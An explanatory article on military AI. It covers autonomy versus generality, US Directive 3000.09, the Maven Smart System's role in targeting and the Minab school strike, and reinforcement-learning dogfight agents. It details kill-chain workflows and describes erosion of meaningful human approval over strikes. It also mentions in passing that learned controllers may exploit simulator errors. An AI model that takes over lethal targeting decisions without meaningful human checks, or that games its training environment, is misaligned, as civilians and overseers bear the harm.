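# Military AI and the Prospect of an AGI Arms Race

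## What autonomy, generality and AGI mean in a military setting

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise need human perception or judgement. It picks vehicles out of drone video, steers aircraft, sorts intelligence reports and proposes which weapon to use against which target. Most of these systems do one fairly specific job.

Some writers argue that military competition will push states into a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work a capable person can do. Some also expect the first AGI to come out of a military or classified project. Both claims are hard to judge when the terms are used loosely. An "autonomous" weapon sounds intelligent, and since autumn 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Neither term, used this way, indicates how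 close anyone is to AGI.

### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI does one job or a small family of related jobs. A program that finds tanks in aerial photographs cannot draft an order or plan a fuel convoy, and it would be just as narrow if it were ten times more accurate.

AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across most fields. People can disagree about whether a particular system is AGI, because they can differ on which tasks make up "most" and how capable the humans in the comparison should be.

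Large language models (LLMs) are the closest systems to generality today. They learn mainly by predicting what comes next in very large amounts of text, and they can write, answer questions, plan and operate software tools. Frontier models are those among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies build most of them, and armed forces generally buy access.

### The kill chain

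Planners divide an attack into steps, which they call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In a strike on a rocket launcher parked under trees, for example, a surveillance drone films the area, and an analyst notices a shape that may be a launcher (find). A closer look confirms what it is and gives its coordinates (fix). The launcher drives off and the drone follows it (track). Staff officers pick a weapon that can reach it, check who else is nearby and take the plan to a commander, who approves the strike (target). An artillery battery fires (engage). The drone films the spot again, and if the launcher is still moving, the team returns to an earlier step (assess).

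Software can take over any one of these steps and leave the rest to people. Image recognition helps with finding, and guidance systems help with engaging. The Maven Smart System, the targeting and battle-management software of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), links several steps. So a statement that an army uses AI in its kill chain is not very informative unless it names the steps. Most of the moral and legal argument is about targeting and engagement, where a person or a system selects what to hit.

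### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, so the battery cannot fire on the launcher until the commander agrees. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the system is running.

A human on the loop who has two seconds to press the stop button may in practice be out of the loop. A human in the loop who approves whatever appears on the screen also adds little judgement. The terms describe where a human sits in the process, but not how much the human contributes.

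Written American doctrine is moving toward less human initiative. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised manual on how its forces choose targets, but didn't announce it. Bloomberg News obtained the manual, and its report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a new chapter on the future. The chapter describes present practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and says this will give way to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is a human on the loop. It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

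A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future, so both positions can be true. But how much human control the official's statement promises depends on which decisions count as critical.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

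The main American rule on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revises a policy from November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop can still count as autonomous.

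A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The directive defines a specific group narrowly, so a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies but a particular model of tank does not. A munition that flies to the formation its operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

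The best-known requirement is that both kinds of weapon be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase sets no fixed level and does not require a person to approve each shot. The engineering requirements are more concrete. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an adversary who takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request further operator input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions off.

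Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must also approve fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

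Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects and not at people. The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or anything that is not a weapon system.

The policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. When the revised directive was released in 2023, the trade publication Breaking Defense quoted an assessment that it forbids no particular weapon and was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision changed little and objected for that reason, calling it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both readings fit the text, which is best understood as a procedure for building autonomous weapons carefully.

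The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but as of mid-November 2026 no new text appears to be public. This section therefore relies on the 2023 version, though a replacement may already exist.

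The pending update has reopened an argument about definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A July 2026 piece in the law and policy journal Just Security argues that people routinely conflate the existing categories and that the directive needs tighter definitions more than an overhaul. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the decision to strike increasingly happens in the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets. It would therefore count any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon, whether or not the software is inside a munition.

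The CSIS proposal follows the logic of the existing definition, which depends on what the human does and doesn't mention hardware. Its drawback is breadth, since it would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. Read loosely, that could include a lot of intelligence software whose output a human still has to act on.

There is little evidence on how closely programmes follow the Pentagon's guidance. The directive tells developers to respect the department's wider principles for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each from a different AI project, out of more than 300 such projects at the Pentagon. Four of the ten said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone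 would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a 2021 memo that is not binding in the way an instruction would be. These caveats do not apply to the staffing figure. The division that helps to teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people and had filled three posts as of February.

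### Separating autonomy from generality

Autonomy is how much a system does without a human deciding or acting. Generality is how wide a range of tasks and situations one system can handle. A machine can have a lot of one and almost none of the other, though people often treat the two as a single measure of how advanced the AI is.

The clearest example is the Phalanx, an automatic close-in gun that the US Navy has had on warships since about 1980. Its radar searches for incoming missiles, its computer works out from speed and heading which of them threaten the ship, and the gun fires and corrects its aim until the missile is gone. Once a sailor has set it to automatic mode, nobody approves the individual shots, because a missile skimming the waves leaves too little time. It is an autonomous weapon by the directive's definition, and it falls under the exemption for supervised defence of crewed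 platforms. It is also extremely narrow. It cannot plan a patrol or tell a fishing boat's crew to move away, and forty years of improvement have made it a better gun without giving it such abilities.

The self-guiding drones used in the war in Ukraine have less autonomy. A small attack drone normally depends on a continuous radio link to its pilot, who steers using its camera feed. Jamming, hills or distance can break that link, often shortly before impact, when the drone is low and close to enemy jammers. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target while the picture is still good, the software locks on to that patch of the image, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way even if the link drops. The American directive, which does not bind Ukraine, would class such a weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target.

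According to CSIS, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that they cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties. Those figures cover all kinds of drones and don't show how autonomous the drones are. CSIS reports that a single strike by a piloted drone typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine, but by its account no one has fielded a drone that carries out a whole mission alone, and Russia's V2U has come closest. The same paper later refers to Russia "fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with that account, but the more detailed statement seems safer. A drone that could plan its own route, find a target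 and attack it with no communications link would have gained more in autonomy than in generality, because it would handle more situations than today's models but still have one job.

The third case is a chatbot on a military network. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. The first was Google's Gemini for Government (Perez, *Pentagon Launches New GenAI.mil Platform*). Officials presented it as a tool for everyday work. A user can ask the model to summarise a regulation, write a spreadsheet formula or compare two supply plans, without anyone having to build a separate program for each request. This makes it far more general than the gun or the drone, though still well short of AGI. It has little autonomy, because it responds when somebody asks and a person then decides what to do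 with the answer. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it because it is not a weapon system.

A military system therefore gets closer to AGI only by becoming more general. A navy could put automatic guns on every ship, and an army could cut the radio link to every drone, without getting any closer to AGI. Uncrewed fighter aircraft are a less obvious case because they have a good deal of autonomy and a somewhat wider set of tasks, but the same test applies.

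Autonomy is also easier for engineers to add than generality. A developer can make a chatbot more autonomous without changing the underlying model, by connecting it to other software and letting it act without asking first. The result is called an AI agent. No comparable step would enable a gun's fire-control computer to read an intelligence report. So if a military system does combine both properties, it is more likely to be a general model that has been given more freedom to act. The Pentagon took a step in that direction in June 2026 when, according to NDTV, it announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting, though officials said that human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

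This combination worries critics most. Researchers and international organisations have long warned about weapons that behave unpredictably or run with little human control. Testers can at least list the conditions a narrow weapon will meet and try most of them. The Pentagon's ethical principles rely on this when they call for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. A general model is valuable because nobody has to define its uses in advance, but that also makes it hard to know what a test has left out. A person who reviews each output will catch some of the surprises, but an agent with authority to act removes that check.

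### The Super Intelligence Office

On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office supports the Maven Smart System and the department's central data platform. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" and would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure military superiority. A reader could easily take the renaming as news of a technical breakthrough.

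In September President Trump signed an executive order changing the vocabulary federal agencies use, replacing "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. His stated reason was that "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal. The Marine Corps told its personnel that SI covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI and that rules on security, purchasing and responsible use have not changed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The renamed office's programmes and contracts also continue unchanged.

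Officials already use the word "superintelligence" for ordinary equipment. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September, he credited "superintelligence", along with cheap computing and commercial manufacturing, with the spread of low-cost precision strike. He was talking about weapons that exist now. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, relaying Breaking Defense, points out that technologists still use the word for a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence overall, and that no such system exists. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) summarizes some experts' view of the government's term as "more aspirational than accurate". An "SI-enabled" weapon in an American government document from late 2026 may therefore be just a drone with image recognition.

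## Project Maven: from labelling drone video to managing strikes

Project Maven began in 2017 with image recognition of this ordinary kind. Drones were sending back far more video than the Pentagon's analysts could watch, and the project was meant to build software to find the parts worth watching. Its main product, the Maven Smart System (MSS), now has a role in every step of the kill chain, and American forces relied on it in the 2026 war with Iran. Maven is probably the best public example of a narrow military AI programme growing into something broader.

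### Finding objects in video

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had more cameras in the air than trained people to watch them. Some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Precise figures for the backlog aren't public, so CSIS offers a commercial comparison. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its satellite images. By that estimate, Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up.

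Maven's first tool was an object detector, a standard tool in computer vision. To build one, people draw a box around every truck, tank or building in thousands of still frames and label each object. Developers then feed the frames to a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, which produces its own boxes and labels, most of them wrong at first. A program measures how far these are from the human ones, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process over the whole collection until the results stop improving.

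Developers then test the network on frames they kept out of training. A common test divides the area where the network's box and the human's box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. If the result is at least 0.5 and the labels match, the detection counts as correct.

On live video, the detector processes frames as they arrive, and a tracking program links the boxes from one frame to the next so that the system treats a moving truck as a single object. Each detection has a confidence score, and the analyst's screen shows only detections that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed targets but produces more false alarms.

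Even a good detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections, because most objects in a landscape aren't targets. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers, and the detector flags 90 percent of the launchers and 2 percent of everything else. It will flag 90 launchers and 198 other vehicles, so fewer than a third of its flags will be right. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general, so people still have to check what the detector flags.

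Few published comparisons of Maven with human analysts exist. The best known, Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024), reports that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven was right closer to 60 percent of the time, and under 30 percent in snow. Detectors often fail like this when conditions differ from those in their training footage. The figures are now old, cover one type of object and leave out false alarms. No equivalent figures appear to be public for the version that American forces used in Iran.

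Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its work on military AI. It then adopted principles against designing or deploying AI for weapons, as *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* recounts. Palantir, a data-integration company, took its place soon afterwards and has been the main contractor since. Google has since returned to military work, and CSIS lists it among the companies that recently agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

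### From detections to strike orders

A detector helps find objects in video, but a strike requires much more information. Before MSS, analysts had to compare drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports across systems that often used incompatible formats, and they sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that people had spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures sound more like an impression than a measurement, but they describe the problem Palantir's software was meant to solve.

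MSS puts all of these sources on one map. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to it in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The detectors belong to other parts of Project Maven, but MSS displays their output as yellow boxes, alongside the positions of friendly forces and civilians.

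Maven also helps users choose a weapon. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other units that could strike it. The user can compare how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it has, then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

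The rocket launcher parked under trees would go through MSS roughly as follows.

| Step | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A detector boxes a shape in the drone video and labels it a possible launcher | An analyst accepts or rejects the label |
| Fix | MSS shows the detection on a map with other intelligence about the same place | The analyst judges whether it is a launcher and whether it is hostile |
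| Track | A tracking program follows the box as the launcher moves | Staff decide whether to keep a drone on it |
| Target | An algorithm ranks the units that could strike it | Staff choose an option and a commander approves it |
| Engage | MSS passes on the order | The crew of the chosen unit fires |
| Assess | New video appears on the same map | Analysts judge whether to strike again |

A person makes every important decision in the table, so this is a system with a human in the loop. But the software strongly influences what that person considers. If the detector misses the launcher, the analyst may have nothing to accept or reject. Staff in a hurry may never look at the option the algorithm ranked ninth. And if an outdated database entry describes a building as a barracks, MSS can present that entry as neatly as a correct one.

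### Adding language models

The newest layer of MSS uses LLMs. Palantir connects them through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which includes tools for analysing uploaded documents, building assistants, and building LLM-powered functions without code. In a demonstration Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asks an assistant about enemy forces in ordinary language. The assistant answers and proposes courses of action, and the analyst uses the same interface to carry parts of the plan forward. The demonstration used a fictional scenario and showed planned features, so it is weak evidence of what MSS does today.

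Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), gave Manson a similar description for her book *Project Maven*. He said LLMs can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. They can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models. For example, a detector might report twelve trucks at a depot one week and forty the next, and an LLM could point out the increase and suggest that a unit is preparing to move. An analyst would then have to decide whether that explanation was sound.

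Anthropic's Claude has been the main model behind this layer, although the Pentagon has since fallen out with the company over limits on its use. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with MSS and other software to identify points of interest. Officials say MSS processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). People can read only a small fraction of those pages, so they depend on the software to find the right ones.

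LLMs make MSS more general, since a user can ask for things that no developer planned. But this generality came from a commercial model that Palantir connected to the platform, not from Maven's detectors or its ranking algorithm. The rest of MSS is still a collection of fairly narrow tools.

### How much faster MSS makes targeting

The 18th Airborne Corps ran an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that, with about 20 people, the corps could match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

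The hundredfold cut in staff is impressive, but it was achieved in an exercise, which is easier than a war. Sensors and communications also improved over the two decades the comparison spans, so MSS was not the only cause. The quoted passage covers efficiency and doesn't give the share of targets that either cell got wrong.

The claims about speed are harder to check. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that LLMs add another fivefold gain, which would make targeting fifty times faster than before Maven if the gains multiply. CSIS repeats the claim without giving a baseline or a method, and the official's agency produced Maven's computer-vision models. Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports Stanley saying that work he demonstrated on MSS in March "literally took hours" when the project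 started. His account at least supports the claim of a large improvement.

In the Iran war, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before MSS. Officials told Terrill that they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets within 96 hours. By September, Stanley was citing 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

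These numbers measure the whole campaign, including its aircraft, missiles and crews, and MSS is only one part of it. Much of the targeting work was also done before the war. A July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets" that the military used in the initial strikes. Stanley's total averages about 340 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's number, which is consistent with planners starting from a long list and then having to find new targets. Depleted munitions or a deliberate opening surge could also explain the difference.

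### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths. It is the worst known case of civilian harm from a strike linked to MSS. Most of what the public knows about the software's part in the strike comes from unnamed officials.

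The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images taken years before the strike showed a playground, and showed that walls and separate entrances had separated the school from the military area. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relaying Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon investigation, reports that an analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019. But the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

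A later check should have caught the error. Intelligence officers are expected to verify old targeting data against newer imagery, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The databases also contained warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

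Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too heavily on AI, particularly MSS, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the school site as a target. These reports do not establish that software chose the school by itself.

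Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to the officials, the mistake was in the database before MSS processed it. But Palantir later built tools to re-review the intelligence behind targets and flag inaccuracies that people might have missed, a source told Bloomberg. That suggests an automatic check was feasible earlier, though outsiders cannot tell whether it would have caught this mistake. The staff seem to have relied on a safeguard that Palantir did not think it had agreed to provide.

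In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. He did not accept responsibility for the strike. Human Rights Watch says that no one has produced evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. If it is right, the strike had no lawful target there, but if Cooper is right, the school's surroundings were a possible target and the legal argument is partly about whether the harm to civilians was excessive. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, but its report is not binding.

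The Pentagon's investigation could settle some of this. In March, officials described a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). An investigator from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial report in April. Senators then demanded the full investigation and a public version by July 20, in a letter posted by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. As of late November, the report does not appear to be public.

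Minab also doesn't show how often MSS contributes to mistakes. The Pentagon has announced how many targets it struck, but there appears to be no public count of how many were wrong. Without that count and a comparable one for campaigns before MSS, it is impossible to say whether the system has made strikes more or less dangerous for civilians.

### Whether fast approval is still a human decision

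Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Free Malaysia Today. Cooper has also said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab.

Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that the officer's approval is much of a safeguard. A targeting officer told Manson in 2024 that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Forty-five seconds is long enough to confirm that a yellow box contains a tank, but not to find out whether a building has become a school since its database entry was written. The officer would have to trust that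 someone else had checked.

A defender of MSS can answer that the time saved comes from clerical work. If Cukor is even roughly right that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data, software could make the process much faster and still leave more time for thought. CSIS makes this case, saying that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The argument is reasonable as a claim about what the software makes possible, but CSIS offers no measurements of judgement quality to support it.

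Commanders can use the time MSS saves to examine each target more carefully or to approve more targets. In the opening days of the Iran war, they seem to have approved more targets. The pressure to do so came from the order for an overwhelming assault, so the software alone is not to blame. But without MSS, the military might not have been able to attempt that pace with the staff it had.

The first-day total is weak evidence in this debate. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel and some targets had been on lists for a long time, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular strike. Minab is better evidence, though it complicates the critics' case too. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders had warnings available and went ahead anyway, a bad human decision that a rule requiring human approval did not prevent.

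The laws of war set a more useful standard than a count of approvals. Human Rights Watch explains that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. By that standard, approval is meaningful when the person giving it has the time, information and authority to refuse. The Pentagon could provide relevant evidence by publishing how often its officers reject MSS's proposals. A very low rejection rate could mean either that the proposals are good or that nobody is checking them, and an independent review of a sample of targets could show which.

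### Program of record and present status

The controversy has not slowed the system's adoption. On March 9, 2026, less than two weeks after Minab, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that MSS become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. He wrote that this would provide "stable, long-term funding". His memo moved oversight from the NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and gave the Army responsibility for future contracts with Palantir. The NGA's imagery portion of Maven had been a program of record since 2023.

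Feinberg wanted the change to take effect by the end of the fiscal year on September 30. On September 22, Harper still described it as an instruction to be carried out, and there appears to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met the deadline. Funding is growing either way. A five-year contract in 2024, worth up to $480 million, was to extend MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion the following year. For fiscal 2027 it has requested $2.3 billion for MSS and a second battle-management platform, the Joint Fires Network.

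The number of users has grown even faster. MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and attributed much of the increase to the Iran war. Since October 1, a new licence has allowed every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, to open accounts. Terrill reports that a Maven application has also replaced the Marines' manual process for filing situation reports, so not all of these users are choosing targets.

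Stanley wants to extend MSS to logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. He told Harper's conference audience that the department is "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply data all the way back to the factories. MSS is also a central part of a larger plan to link sensors and weapons across all the services. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide that plan and had not set concrete goals for tracking progress.

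Allies are divided over whether to buy MSS. NATO acquired it for its European military headquarters in 2025 and declared it fully operational in June 2026, but Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. In April, the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying it because he did not want a private company's employees to access a national military database. Palantir says that customers can run the software without its staff and that neither it nor the US government can switch the software off remotely. Poland has accepted similar assurances. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that Poland recently signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million to give every branch of its armed forces access to MSS, with the servers and encryption keys under exclusive Polish control.

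## Autonomous fighter aircraft: from simulated dogfights to production

Maven's software helps people decide what to strike. The US Air Force also wants software that can fly a fighter, and in June 2026 it ordered its first uncrewed fighters, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), into production. The best-known early test of such software was a simulated contest in 2020, which the software won easily under rules that favored it.

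### How a program learns to dogfight

A dogfight is a close-range air battle in which each pilot tries to point a gun at the other aircraft while staying out of its line of fire. Researchers have tried to automate it since the 1950s, often by turning expert pilots' knowledge into rules. A newer method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring higher rewards. This trial and error suits dogfighting better than the labelled frames used to train Maven's detectors, because nobody could label the correct stick position for every moment of a fight.

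*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes one such agent, PHANG-MAN. Lockheed Martin built it for a 2020 competition held by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its input is a list of numbers that include its own aircraft's position, speed, acceleration, orientation, fuel and thrust, and the opponent's position, velocity, orientation and remaining health. It sets the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second.

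In the simulator, an aircraft damages its opponent whenever the opponent is between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone extending from the aircraft's nose. The simulator doesn't model bullets. The damage per second is (3000 − d) / 2500, where d is the distance in feet, so it falls from 1 at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft loses when its health runs out or it drops below 1,000 feet. If neither happens within five minutes, the fight is a draw.

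An untrained agent that moves its controls at random would almost never get an opponent into that cone, so it would earn almost no reward and have little to learn from. The Lockheed team therefore added smaller rewards and penalties along the way, a technique called reward shaping. The agent lost points when its nose pointed away from the opponent, when the opponent could aim at it and when it flew too low.

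The team used different rewards to train three policies (rules that map what the agent observes to what it does), so each fought differently. One learned to get behind the opponent, where the opponent can do little to shake it off. The other two learned to shoot from any direction, including head on, and one of them took more risks to get close. A separate network, the selector, chose among the three policies ten times a second.

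The learning method, soft actor-critic, uses two kinds of neural network. The actor picks the control settings, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from them. Training moves the critic's estimates toward the rewards received, then moves the actor toward choices with high estimates. The actor maximises the expected sum of r + αH over the fight, where r is the reward at each step, H measures how random the actor's choices are, and α sets the weight given to H. The H term keeps the agent trying alternatives, so it doesn't settle too early on one manoeuvre.

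Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 percent. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away is worth about 60 percent of an immediate one, and one ten seconds away is worth less than 1 percent. The selector takes fewer steps per second, so its rewards lose value more slowly, but one ten seconds away is still worth only about 37 percent of an immediate one. These settings suit a gunfight, but they also show how narrow the agent is, since nothing in its training rewarded it for landing, saving fuel for the trip home or checking whether the other aircraft was hostile.

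The agent trains in simulation first because the method needs a huge number of fights, and an untrained agent would crash in many of them. One of Lockheed's training runs involved tens of thousands of engagements. Even 10,000 five-minute fights would take more than 800 flying hours. A simulated crash destroys no aircraft, and one rented server could run 21 copies of the environment at once. The three policies still took up to a month to reach their best performance. The team started the agent against easy scripted opponents, then added harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent.

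### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials as a low-risk start to a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which was meant to build trust in AI for air combat. Eight teams entered programs that ranged from written rules to pure machine learning. In the three-day final, the programs fought scripted opponents and then each other, and the best four went into a knockout round. The agent from Heron Systems, a small American company, beat Lockheed's in the last match.

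Heron's agent also beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, the result that made the news. Pope and colleagues report that PHANG-MAN beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course by the same score.

The simulator helped the AI agents in several ways. It gave each agent its opponent's exact position, even when the opponent was directly behind it, whereas a human pilot has to look around and estimate. The gun could not run out of ammunition, and it always damaged an opponent inside the cone.

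Head-on attacks were especially valuable under these rules. Air forces restrict head-on gun attacks in training because the two fighters could collide, so pilots get little practice at them. PHANG-MAN, which had no habit of avoiding such attacks, took aggressive shots from head on and from the side, and exploited any mistake that let it get behind the human pilot.

Five games are also a small sample. An agent with a 55 percent chance of winning each game would win five in a row about one time in twenty. The scores are good evidence that the agents were better than those pilots at this game, but weak evidence of how much better. The game left out missiles, wingmen, ground defences and the need to identify the other aircraft.

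### From the simulator to a real F-16

ACE then moved its agents to the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. In 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first flights in which AI flew an F-16 against a human-piloted one in close-range combat scenarios.

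The programme reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI, but officials said they never had to during the dogfights. Officials did not disclose who won.

The flights show that a test team could keep revising this kind of software between flights without losing an aircraft, but without a score they don't show that AI can beat a human pilot in the air. The line count is a poor measure of progress because it includes repairs as well as improvements. Even so, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight is a lot for code that can crash an aircraft.

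A learned controller can fail in flight even if it excels in simulation. Real sensor readings are noisy and arrive slightly late, and wind and fuel load change how the aircraft responds. The controller may also have learned tricks that work only because of an error in the simulator.

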